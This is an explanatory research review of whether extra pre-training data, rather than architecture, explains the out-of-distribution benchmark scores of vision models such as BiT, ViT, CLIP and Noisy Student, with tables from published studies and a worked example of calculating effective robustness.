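# Does large-scale pre-training confound out-of-distribution benchmark results for vision models?

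## What are these models and tests, and how could training data distort the comparison?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. For more than a decade, researchers have ranked classifiers on ImageNet-1k, a benchmark with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 separate test images. The share of test images that a model labels correctly is called its in-distribution (ID) accuracy because the training and test images were collected in the same way. Outside the benchmark, classifiers also have to handle foggy scenes, odd camera angles and drawings, so researchers have built other test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the source, viewpoint, style or quality of the pictures. A model's score on one of these sets is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and a model that keeps most of its accuracy there counts as robust.

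Many of the highest OOD scores published between 2019 and 2021 came from models trained on collections ten to several hundred times larger than ImageNet-1k, either before training on ImageNet-1k or instead of it. Their high scores could be due to better network design, the extra images, or exposure during training to the kinds of pictures that were meant to be unfamiliar.

### How the models learned

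A classifier has a backbone, which turns pixels into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. In pre-training, both parts learn to predict the labels of a large general dataset. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to the task on which it will be judged. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) pre-trained a network to predict Instagram hashtags, replaced its final layer with one that had an output for each target class, and trained the whole network further on the target images. One can also freeze the backbone and train only the new layer. On ImageNet-1k, the network reached 83.6% accuracy with a frozen backbone and 84.2% with fine-tuning, so the features learned from Instagram were already nearly sufficient for ImageNet.

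At this scale nobody checks the labels by hand. The Facebook team picked a list of hashtags, downloaded public images that carried at least one of them, and merged synonyms, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became a single label. Labels taken from hashtags, captions or web signals without an annotator's check are called weak labels. The team's largest run used 3.5 billion images and about 17,000 hashtags. For the models that Facebook released as ResNeXt-WSL, PyTorch's download page, *ResNext WSL*, gives 940 million images and 1,500 hashtags. However, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) lists 3.5 billion images for the 829-million-parameter version. The team had matched the smaller hashtag list to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With roughly a billion images in each case, the matched list gave better ImageNet-1k accuracy than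 the longer lists did, so the choice of pre-training labels favored ImageNet.

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, trained the same family of Google networks on three datasets, which makes the role of the data easier to see. The suffixes S, M and L refer to the dataset and its training schedule, not the size of the network. BiT-S used only ImageNet-1k. BiT-M used ImageNet-21k, the public collection of 14.2 million images from which ImageNet-1k derives. BiT-L used JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of about 300 million images in 18,291 classes, with automatically assigned labels, roughly a fifth of which are wrong. With the largest network used for both, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.30% for BiT-S to 85.39% for BiT-M.

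BiT and ResNeXt-WSL are convolutional networks, the dominant design of the 2010s. These networks pass small filters over an image, which builds in two assumptions: neighbouring pixels are related, and an object remains the same object when it moves across the frame. The Vision Transformer (ViT), described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), drops most of these assumptions. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned marker of its position, and feeds the sequence to a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16, and any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on. The network therefore has to learn from examples how the patches are spatially related. When trained only on ImageNet-1k without strong regularization,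 ViT scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but it matched or beat them after pre-training on 14 to 300 million images. Because ViT was introduced together with this need for more data, comparisons between it and convolutional networks can also reflect differences in training data.

Two further models use extra images labeled by another network. For Noisy Student, Xie and colleagues trained a teacher network on ImageNet-1k, discarded the labels of the JFT images, and used the teacher to predict new ones. They kept images on which a classifier was reasonably confident, up to 130,000 per class, which left 81 million distinct images. They then trained a larger student network on these and ImageNet-1k together, distorting the images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. They ran three rounds, using the student from each round as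 the teacher for the next. The final model scored 88.4% on ImageNet, 3.4 points above the best earlier network of its family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of that gain to the larger network and 2.9 to the training method with its extra images.

SWSL, short for semi-weakly supervised learning, is Facebook's successor to ResNeXt-WSL. In *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019) used the hashtags only to train a teacher model. The teacher ranked a pool of Instagram images for each ImageNet class, and a student model trained on the top-ranked images and was then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. According to PyTorch's *Semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised ImageNet Models*, the pool held 940 million images and the student trained on 64 million of them. Comparisons can use either number. In *Partial success in closing the gap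 between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) list SWSL at 940 million.

OpenAI's CLIP has no fixed list of classes. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries and taking at most 20,000 pairs for each. One network encodes the image as a vector and a second encodes the text. Each training batch contains 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible combinations of image and text. Training pulls the vectors of the true pairs together and pushes all the others apart. To classify a picture, the user encodes the name or description of every candidate class and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled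 examples from the target dataset. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet without being trained on ImageNet's own training set of 1.28 million images. Zero-shot testing is also possible without text. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested a BiT network this way by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's.

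| Model | Architecture | Pre-training set | Images | Kind of label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | ResNet (convolutional) | ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | Annotators' labels | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| BiT-M | ResNet | ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | Annotators' labels | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
| BiT-L | ResNet | JFT-300M | About 300 million | Weak: automatic pipeline, about 20% noisy | Kolesnikov and colleagues |
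| ResNeXt-WSL (released models) | ResNeXt-101 (convolutional) | Instagram | 940 million | Weak: 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet-1k | PyTorch |
| SWSL | ResNet and ResNeXt | Instagram | 64 million for the student, from a pool of 940 million | Teacher's predictions; hashtags for the teacher only | PyTorch |
| ViT | Vision Transformer | ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M | 1.3, 14 or 303 million | As for BiT | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
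| Noisy Student | EfficientNet-L2 (convolutional) | JFT-300M without its labels, with ImageNet-1k | 81 million distinct JFT images, from about 300 million | Teacher's predictions; annotators' labels for ImageNet-1k | Xie and colleagues |
| CLIP | ResNet or Vision Transformer, with a text encoder | Image-text pairs from the web | 400 million | Weak: accompanying text | Radford and colleagues |

Outsiders cannot inspect the largest of these collections. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that other groups could not learn exactly which Instagram images they had used, and they described JFT-300M as the product of a proprietary process. Anyone can browse a hashtag to get an impression of the Instagram data, but they cannot search the collection for a particular test image.

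### What the tests contain

Six test sets recur in this literature.

- ImageNet-V2 is a replication. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure to obtain 10,000 new images, on which models lost 11 to 14 percentage points.
- *ObjectNet* has 50,000 images of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and deliberately no training set; evaluators usually score the 113 of its 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k.
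- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, consists of 7,500 unmodified images in 200 classes that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 renditions, meaning depictions such as drawings, sculptures and toys, again in 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, offers sketch-like images on the scale of the ImageNet validation set and in the same categories.
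- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, takes the validation images themselves and applies 15 kinds of damage, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each.

ImageNet-C is the only synthetic test among them, meaning that its makers altered existing images by algorithm. The others use pictures that people found or took.

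In every case "out-of-distribution" means out of the distribution of ImageNet-1k. Geirhos and colleagues, who tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 such datasets, say the datasets are all meant to test ImageNet-trained models. ImageNet-A shows how strong this dependence can be. For its dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 images from the nature website iNaturalist and deleted every one that their ResNet-50 filter could recognise, which left 8,925. An algorithm cut these to a varied shortlist of 1,452, from which the team chose 80 by hand. People still label about 90% of the finished dataset correctly, so the difficulty comes from weaknesses that ImageNet-1k training produces in a network. A network trained on a billion Instagram photographs may have different weaknesses.

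Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the shift relative to ImageNet. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in a network's feature space. ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set. Computing ImageNet-A's distance from JFT-300M would require access to JFT-300M. A companion dataset tests OOD detection, the separate task of noticing images from classes a model never learned. For that dataset, they did advise users to train only on the ImageNet-1k classes, because training on the full ImageNet collection makes the test trivial.

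### Three ways for the data to mislead

A confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes the two go together whether or not one produces the other. If doctors give a new drug mainly to young patients, recovery rates will flatter the drug even if it does nothing. For image models the relevant quantities are the architecture, the pre-training data, the ID accuracy and the OOD score, with these arrows between them:

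- architecture → OOD score, the effect that a comparison of architectures is after;
- pre-training data → architecture, because a laboratory with more images will pick a larger or less constrained network to make use of them;
- architecture → ID accuracy, and pre-training data → ID accuracy;
- ID accuracy → OOD score, where ID accuracy stands for general skill at recognising the classes;
- pre-training data → OOD score, directly, when the training images resemble the test images.

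Credit due to the data can go to the architecture. ImageNet accuracies are enough to show it. The large ViT with JFT pre-training scores 87.76% and BiT-M scores 85.39%, which looks like an advantage of more than two points for transformers. But BiT-M had ImageNet-21k to learn from, not JFT. With JFT on both sides the figures are 87.76% for ViT and 87.54% for BiT; with ImageNet-21k on both sides they are 85.30% and 85.39%. Most of the apparent advantage was a difference in data. Even the matched pairs are not a clean experiment, since that ViT has 307 million parameters and the BiT network 928 million, and their training recipes differ too. (ViT's real gain here was in cost: on JFT it needed about a fourteenth of the computing time.)

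Higher general accuracy can also be mistaken for robustness. Recht and colleagues found that, across dozens of models, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 follows a straight line equal to 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. If the line holds slightly beyond the range of models used to fit it, BiT-M's lead of 4.09 points over BiT-S on ImageNet should produce a lead of about 4.5 points on ImageNet-V2. Reporting those 4.5 points as a gain in robustness would count the ordinary accuracy gain twice. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) write that standard accuracy "acts as a confounder", and they count only the accuracy a model achieves above such a line, which they call effective robustness. In strict causal terms, ID accuracy is more of a mediator, because it is a step on the path from data to OOD score, but "confounder"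 still fits their question of whether a model does better under distribution shift than its standard accuracy alone would predict.

Finally, the training data may include images like those in the test, so that the test is no longer unfamiliar. Sample contamination means that the training set contains copies or near copies of test images. Domain contamination means that it contains images that merely share the test set's style or type of damage, such as other people's sketches of other dogs. Model makers have mostly guarded against copies. Kolesnikov and colleagues removed from JFT-300M the images that also appeared in their test sets, and Mahajan and colleagues searched for duplicates and counted them. Neither procedure addresses domain contamination. Radford and colleagues wanted their 500,000 search queries to cover as many visual concepts as possible, and it would be surprising if the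 images they collected included no drawings. A model that recognises a new sketch after training on thousands of others has a useful skill, but its score no longer measures how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of image.

Comparing models with the same architecture avoids crediting the architecture for an effect of the training data, but it doesn't show whether a gain in robustness comes from higher overall accuracy or from training on images that resemble the test images. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared two copies of one ResNeXt-101 design, one trained on ImageNet and the other pre-trained on Instagram, and reasoned that any difference must come from the training data. That is correct, but the data could have helped in either way. The Instagram copy was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images (82.2% against 79.3%), so some of its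 advantage on corrupted images would be expected from accuracy alone. Some may also come from the Instagram photographs themselves, many of which are blurred, badly lit or heavily compressed.

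## How much do out-of-distribution scores rise with extra pre-training data?

Orhan tested two copies of ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-C, one trained on ImageNet alone and one also trained on Instagram photographs. The benchmark's score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Evaluators divide a model's error rate on each of 15 kinds of image damage by the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the results. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. The ImageNet copy scored 66.6 and the Instagram copy 51.7, a drop of 22%. The best earlier result Orhan lists is 60.4. The error rate on undamaged ImageNet images fell by 14%, so the Instagram photographs helped more on damaged images than on clean ones.

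Orhan also used ImageNet-P, a companion test that turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames, gradually applying a change such as tilting, zoom blur or brightening. Its main score, the flip rate, measures how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next, again relative to AlexNet. Three wider networks trained on the same Instagram photographs make it possible to compare results by model size.

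| Network width | Training data | ImageNet-1k accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-P flip rate (lower is better) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet-1k | 79.3% | 66.6 | 46.1 | 25.9% |
| 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 82.2% | 51.7 | 38.8 | 39.1% |
| 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 48.8 | 32.7 | 42.7% |
| 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.1% | 47.0 | 29.7 | 40.6% |
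| 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet-1k | 85.4% | 45.7 | 27.8 | 42.8% |

On ImageNet-C, the change of data lowered error by 14.9 points and the extra width lowered it by another 6.0. On ImageNet-P, width had the larger effect, at 11.0 points compared with 7.3 for data. Crediting data with the whole difference between the largest Instagram model and the ImageNet copy therefore overstates its effect, slightly on ImageNet-C and badly on ImageNet-P. Orhan also reports large gains on ImageNet-A, where the biggest model set a record in December 2019.

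The last column of the table measures a known weakness of ImageNet classifiers, which tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on outline. The test images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, among those that match either. Pre-training on a billion photographs raised it from 25.9% to 39.1%, and the wider networks reached at most 42.8%. People score 95.9%, and a ResNet-50 that earlier researchers had trained to rely on shape scored 81%. The Instagram models also remained easy to fool deliberately. The Instagram copy kept 34.4% accuracy when an attacker computed small pixel changes in ten steps, while the ImageNet copy fell to zero, but with fifty steps the Instagram copy fell to 0.1%.

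### Images, training time and network size

Larger datasets usually come with longer training and larger networks. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues varied the three separately in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They pre-trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on subsets of ImageNet-21k ranging from 1.28 to 13 million images. They combined each subset with each of five training lengths, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, then fine-tuned all the models on ImageNet-1k in the same way.

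The results below for the larger network are percentage reductions in errors relative to the version trained on the fewest images for the shortest time. If that version got 50% of a test set wrong, a 20% reduction would bring the error rate to 40%.

| Test | Ten times the training, same images | Ten times the images, same training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.3% | 20.7% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.2% | 25.9% | 38.7% |
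| ImageNet-V2 | −4.9% | 25.7% | 32.3% |
| ObjectNet | −3.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |

Longer training on the small dataset barely helped, and it increased errors on two tests. More images helped on every test, even without longer training. Longer training alone is therefore unlikely to explain pre-trained models' scores, although the models need it to benefit fully from the data.

The benefit of a larger network depended on the amount of data. On the longest schedule with ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million images, replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger network changed the number of errors by less than 5% on all four tests. With ImageNet-21k's 13 million images, the same replacement removed 16% to 28% of the errors. No fixed share of the improvement can therefore be attributed to network size, and an evaluator who tests it on ImageNet-1k alone may find that it hardly matters. When Djolonga and colleagues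 repeated the experiment with subsets of JFT containing up to 13 million images, more images and longer training together removed 22% to 31% of the ResNet-50's errors on the same four tests.

The team pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 plain backgrounds and varied the objects' size, position and rotation to see what the networks had become better at. With 1.28 million pre-training images, the larger network was 47% as accurate on objects filling about a tenth of the picture as on objects filling the whole picture. With 13 million images, it was about 60% as accurate. Accuracy on rotated and off-centre objects also moved closer to accuracy on upright, central ones. Some of the gain on natural test sets, particularly ObjectNet, may come from this improvement on objects with unusual positions and sizes.

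### Distorted images and human observers

Geirhos and colleagues used tests that relied more on artificial distortion. Five of their 17 datasets change the style of the image, for example to a sketch, a silhouette or a painting-like texture. The other twelve apply noise, blur, rotation, loss of contrast and similar changes, most of them at several strengths. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. The team converted the models' 1,000-class outputs to the same 16 categories.

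| Model | Training images, as listed by Geirhos and colleagues | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| DenseNet-201 (convolutional) | ImageNet-1k | 62.1% | 0.212 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-152x2 | 14 million | 69.4% | 0.243 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
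| ViT-S | ImageNet-1k | 57.9% | 0.216 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k (doubtful) | 65.8% | 0.223 |
| ViT-B (14M) | 14 million | 66.9% | 0.209 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1k (doubtful) | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L (14M) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The three ResNet-50 rows are the most closely comparable. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k is associated with a gain of 9.5 points, and pre-training on SWSL's Instagram images with a gain of 11.8. The Instagram collection is many times larger, whether one counts the pool of 940 million images or the 64 million that the student used, yet its gain is only 2.3 points higher. The training methods also differ, so this is weak evidence for diminishing returns, but it shows that the number of images is a poor predictor of the size of the gain.

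Noisy Student's lead of almost ten points over the next model is hard to attribute to its data, because its training deliberately distorted the images and the tests consist largely of distortions. Another result from the same experiment shows how much training on altered images can matter. SimCLR, which learns from ImageNet images without their labels, reached 67.7% in its widest version and 59.6% at the ordinary width of a ResNet-50, without any extra photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary supervised networks of the same width did just as well when trained with the same random crops, color changes and blur. Extra data can also fail to help. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 in place of the Vision Transformer did poorly on nearly all the distortions, despite CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs.

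The team fitted a regression to all 52 models, predicting OOD accuracy from architecture and whether a model had trained on more than ImageNet-1k. Dataset size had a very clear effect (p < 0.00000001). Transformers had no significant advantage of their own (p = 0.86), though the benefit of extra data differed between the two architectures. The size of the data effect may be overstated, because the small-data group includes AlexNet and other old or very compact networks with accuracies near 40%, which widen the gap between the groups.

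The best transformer did better than the human observers on average, and Noisy Student did so by a wide margin. People might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to view each image. A person and a model can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so the table also includes error consistency. Its calculation starts with the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For example, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of images by chance. Dividing the difference by its largest possible value gives a score of 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical patterns of error.

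On this measure, more accurate models were not reliably more human-like. CLIP came closest to people, at 0.281, while Noisy Student, the most accurate model, scored below a plain ResNet-50. These scores are averages over 17 datasets, and the pattern differed between them. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, texture-shape conflicts and blurred images, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and models with extra data scored higher than the rest. The other twelve datasets showed no such link between accuracy and human-like errors.

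### Which images had the transformers seen?

The table marks two entries as doubtful because the models' origin is unclear. Geirhos and colleagues downloaded ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L from timm, a public library of trained networks, and describe them as trained on ImageNet. They concluded from the models' scores that transformers trained on a million images already outperform standard convolutional networks, and that more data improves performance further.

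However, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) used a ViT-B and a ViT-L with the same patch size from the same library, timm, and describes both as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. It adds that timm often has no version trained on ImageNet-1k alone, mostly because some of these architectures perform poorly without more data. This is not conclusive, because a library can replace the weights behind a model name from one year to the next. But the scores also suggest that the ViT-B and ViT-L listed as trained without ImageNet-21k had in fact used it. Officially adding ImageNet-21k improved ViT-B by 1.1 points and ViT-L by 2.7, compared with 9.5 for the ResNet-50. The ViT-L listed without it also beat the best supervised convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1k by 8.5 points, although ViT's inventors had found that it lagged behind such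 networks when trained only on ImageNet-1k.

ViT-S scored 57.9%, within the ordinary range for convolutional networks, so its description may well be right. If the other two descriptions are wrong, the experiment provides little evidence that transformers do better than convolutional networks with equal data, and the regression included two pre-trained models among those without extra data. File names don't reliably show what data a model was pre-trained on. The two transformers that are listed with 14 million images came from files whose names end in "imagenet1k", which, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, refers to the fine-tuning data.

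### The same design with and without ImageNet-21k

Pinto and colleagues also make a cleaner comparison, using models whose training data are all known. They tested ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 88 million parameters that borrows design choices from transformers, and Swin-B, a transformer with 87 million parameters that processes the image in local windows. For each model, they compared a version trained only on ImageNet-1k with one first trained on ImageNet-21k.

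| Test | ConvNeXt-B without | ConvNeXt-B with | Gain (points) | Swin-B without | Swin-B with | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 83.73% | 85.53% | 1.80 | 83.08% | 84.81% | 1.73 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.69% | 75.43% | 1.74 | 72.10% | 75.07% | 2.97 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.79% | 52.63% | 16.84 | 34.39% | 49.88% | 15.49 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.72% | 62.46% | 10.74 | 47.20% | 59.81% | 12.61 |
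| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.27% | 48.62% | 10.35 | 32.62% | 45.43% | 12.81 |

The gain on ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, is about as small as on ImageNet. The gain is six to seven times as large as on ImageNet for renditions and sketches, and about nine times as large for ImageNet-A. The larger ConvNeXt-L follows the same pattern, gaining 2.13 points on ImageNet-1k, 2.76 on ImageNet-V2 and 17.69 on ImageNet-A.

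A low starting score leaves more room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. With the extra images, ConvNeXt-B's errors fell by 11% on ImageNet-1k, 7% on ImageNet-V2, 17% on ImageNet-Sketch, 22% on ImageNet-R and 26% on ImageNet-A, so the proportional reduction was largest on the three sets of unusual pictures. It would take a separate calculation to tell whether those reductions are larger than the rise in ordinary accuracy would predict.

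The small gain on ImageNet-V2 seems to conflict with the experiment on ImageNet-21k subsets, where errors on the same test fell by up to 32%. The difference probably comes from the networks each study started with. Djolonga and colleagues started with a network pre-trained briefly on 1.28 million images spread over about 21,000 classes, so it had seen few examples of each. Pinto and colleagues started with networks already fully trained on the test's 1,000 classes, so extra images could add less to their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

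The way an evaluator crops and resizes the test images can matter as much as pre-training. The comparison above uses the settings that timm recommends for each model. When Pinto and colleagues switched from a single standard procedure to those settings, the largest BiT-M network's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 30.84% to 58.52%, while ConvNeXt-B's did not change. Comparing one model's published score with a new measurement of another can therefore show an apparent pre-training effect that comes from image size. Djolonga and colleagues had also found earlier that changing the test resolution raised the scores of most models they tried on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

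### Averages over hundreds of models

Two architectures are a small sample, but Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 publicly available models in *Beyond Accuracy*. To score OOD robustness, they divide a model's accuracy on ImageNet-R, sketches, stylized images, edge drawings and silhouettes by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy, then take the geometric mean of these ratios. A single very low ratio can pull the mean down sharply.

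For 16 transformer designs available in both versions, pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised the average from 0.61 to 0.69, a difference significant only at the 10% level. For 14 convolutional designs, the average stayed at 0.60. The convolutional designs' ordinary accuracy rose from 82% to 84%, so their accuracy on the unusual images also rose, but only in proportion. This effect is much weaker than ConvNeXt-B's. The tests may be part of the reason, since three of the five sets contain artificial images that Pinto and colleagues did not use for their comparison, and the selection of networks also differs. Even so, ConvNeXt-B's ten-point gains on renditions may not be typical of convolutional networks.

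Thirteen models trained in the manner of Noisy Student and SWSL also showed no gain on average, scoring 0.59, the same as their supervised counterparts. Individual models varied widely around such averages, and an EfficientNet-B6 trained with Noisy Student reached 0.83. Models can also score high without extra images. Hiera-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet-1k first without labels and then with them, scored 0.76, above the average for transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

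The largest difference was for vision-language models, such as CLIP. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of them with supervised models built on the same backbones, and the average score was 1.00 for the vision-language models and 0.56 for the supervised ones. The 1.00 partly reflects the scoring method, so it does not show perfect robustness. On four of the five test sets, models choose among 16 broad categories, which is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. The score is also divided by ordinary accuracy, and the vision-language models' lower accuracy (74% against 81%) raised their result. On corrupted images they had no advantage, scoring 0.60 against 0.62.

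Vision-language models also lead on plain OOD accuracy, without the division, making up 14 of the top 15 models. The best, SigLIP2-L, reached 87%. The one exception, DINOv2, learned from 142 million images without text and reached 79%. Hesse and colleagues take this as evidence that language contributes something beyond the size of the dataset. The comparison cannot establish that, because the vision-language training sets whose names state a size hold between 400 million and 2 billion examples, roughly 3 to 14 times as many as DINOv2 had. Hesse and colleagues also accept that the vision-language training sets include images similar in style to the tests, and that this accounts for some of the lead.

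## How can a gain in robustness be told from a gain in ordinary accuracy?

Pinto and colleagues found that adding ImageNet-21k pre-training to ConvNeXt-B raised its accuracy by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 10.7 points on renditions. To find out how much of the 10.7-point gain comes from higher ordinary accuracy, an evaluator has to estimate what an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score on renditions.

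Higher OOD accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is more robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift while the first loses only 5. The size of the drop isn't a fair measure either, because it changes with standard accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, the line that Recht and colleagues found gives an expected drop of 12.5 points for a model at 70% and 10.9 points for a model at 85%.

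### Calculating effective robustness

The calculation starts with a set of baseline models trained only on ImageNet-1k, without any technique meant to improve robustness. The evaluator records each model's ID and OOD accuracy and converts both to logits. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. Going from 90% to 95% raises the logit by 0.75, almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because straight lines fitted best on it:

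logit(OOD accuracy) = w · logit(ID accuracy) + b

Linear regression on the baseline models gives the slope w and the intercept b. For any other model, the evaluator puts its ID accuracy into the formula, converts the result back to a percentage, and subtracts that expected score from the actual one:

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy expected from ID accuracy

In an invented test with w = 1 and b = −0.6, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by 0.55. The factor is the same for every model because the slope, w, is 1. A baseline model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2.2 to 1, or 68.7%. At 85% ID accuracy, the expected OOD accuracy is 75.7%. If pre-training lifts the model from 80% to 85% on the ordinary test and from 68.7% to 78% on the shifted one, it gains 9.3 points under the shift. Its higher ordinary accuracy accounts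 for 7.0 of them, and the other 2.3 are effective robustness.

That answer is sensitive to the slope. A line with w = 1.2 also passing through 80% and 68.7% would predict 76.9% for the improved model, reducing the model's effective robustness to 1.1 points. An error in the slope matters most for models more accurate than all the baseline models, as the best pre-trained models often are.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice, since a training technique may lower both ordinary and OOD accuracy yet leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in OOD accuracy between a model with an intervention and the same model without it (9.3 points in the invented example). Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, shows why both measures matter. On a test of whether models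 recognise an object in every one of a series of similar video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Results from 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including 30 models trained on substantially more data than ImageNet-1k. As a baseline, they fitted a line to 78 standard models, relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on a shifted test set. On ImageNet-V2 the standard models fell almost exactly on the line, with an r² of 1.00, where 1 means that the line explains all the differences between models. On ObjectNet, r² was 0.95. Models with different architectures fell at different points along the line but hardly ever off it, although the 2020 testbed's standard models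 did not include Vision Transformers.

Extra data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural test sets, but on ImageNet-V2 the improvement was small and some models showed none. If the testbed includes a model of the same design trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the last column below gives that model's effective robustness.

| Network | Extra data | ImageNet-1k accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) | Same design without extra data (points) |
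|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 2.09 | 0.27 |
| ResNeXt-101, width 8 | Instagram | 82.7% | 1.59 | −0.34 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | Instagram | 81.2% | 1.35 | −0.77 |
| Noisy Student | JFT-300M without its labels | 88.3% | 1.11 | not tested |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2% | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| BiT-M, five networks | ImageNet-21k | 80.4% to 85.2% | −1.35 to −0.31 | not tested |

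The three wider Instagram ResNeXts scored between 1.26 and 1.54, so about 1.5 points is typical for the group. These values are small compared with the scatter of the standard models, which range from about 0.9 points below the line to 1.0 above it. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained without extra data, is almost as far above the line as Noisy Student. Noisy Student's value also depends on extrapolation, because the most accurate standard model reached 84.7% on ImageNet, 3.6 points below Noisy Student.

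Comparing each model with its counterpart in the last column removes some of this scatter. By this comparison, pre-training on the Instagram photographs added about 1.9 points of effective robustness to the ResNeXt-101 and, with SWSL's training method, 2.1 to the ResNet-50. Pre-training on JFT's 300 million images added none to the ResNet-101. The ResNeXt-101 also gained 3.4 points on ImageNet itself. On Recht and colleagues' line, that corresponds to a gain of about 3.8 points on ImageNet-V2, so ordinary accuracy accounts for roughly two-thirds of the model's improvement there.

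The ResNet-152 at the top of the table shows why relative robustness matters. It has the highest effective robustness in the testbed, but it is two points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard ResNet-152. By the same line, its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 should be about half a point lower too, so it is probably no better than the standard model on the new images.

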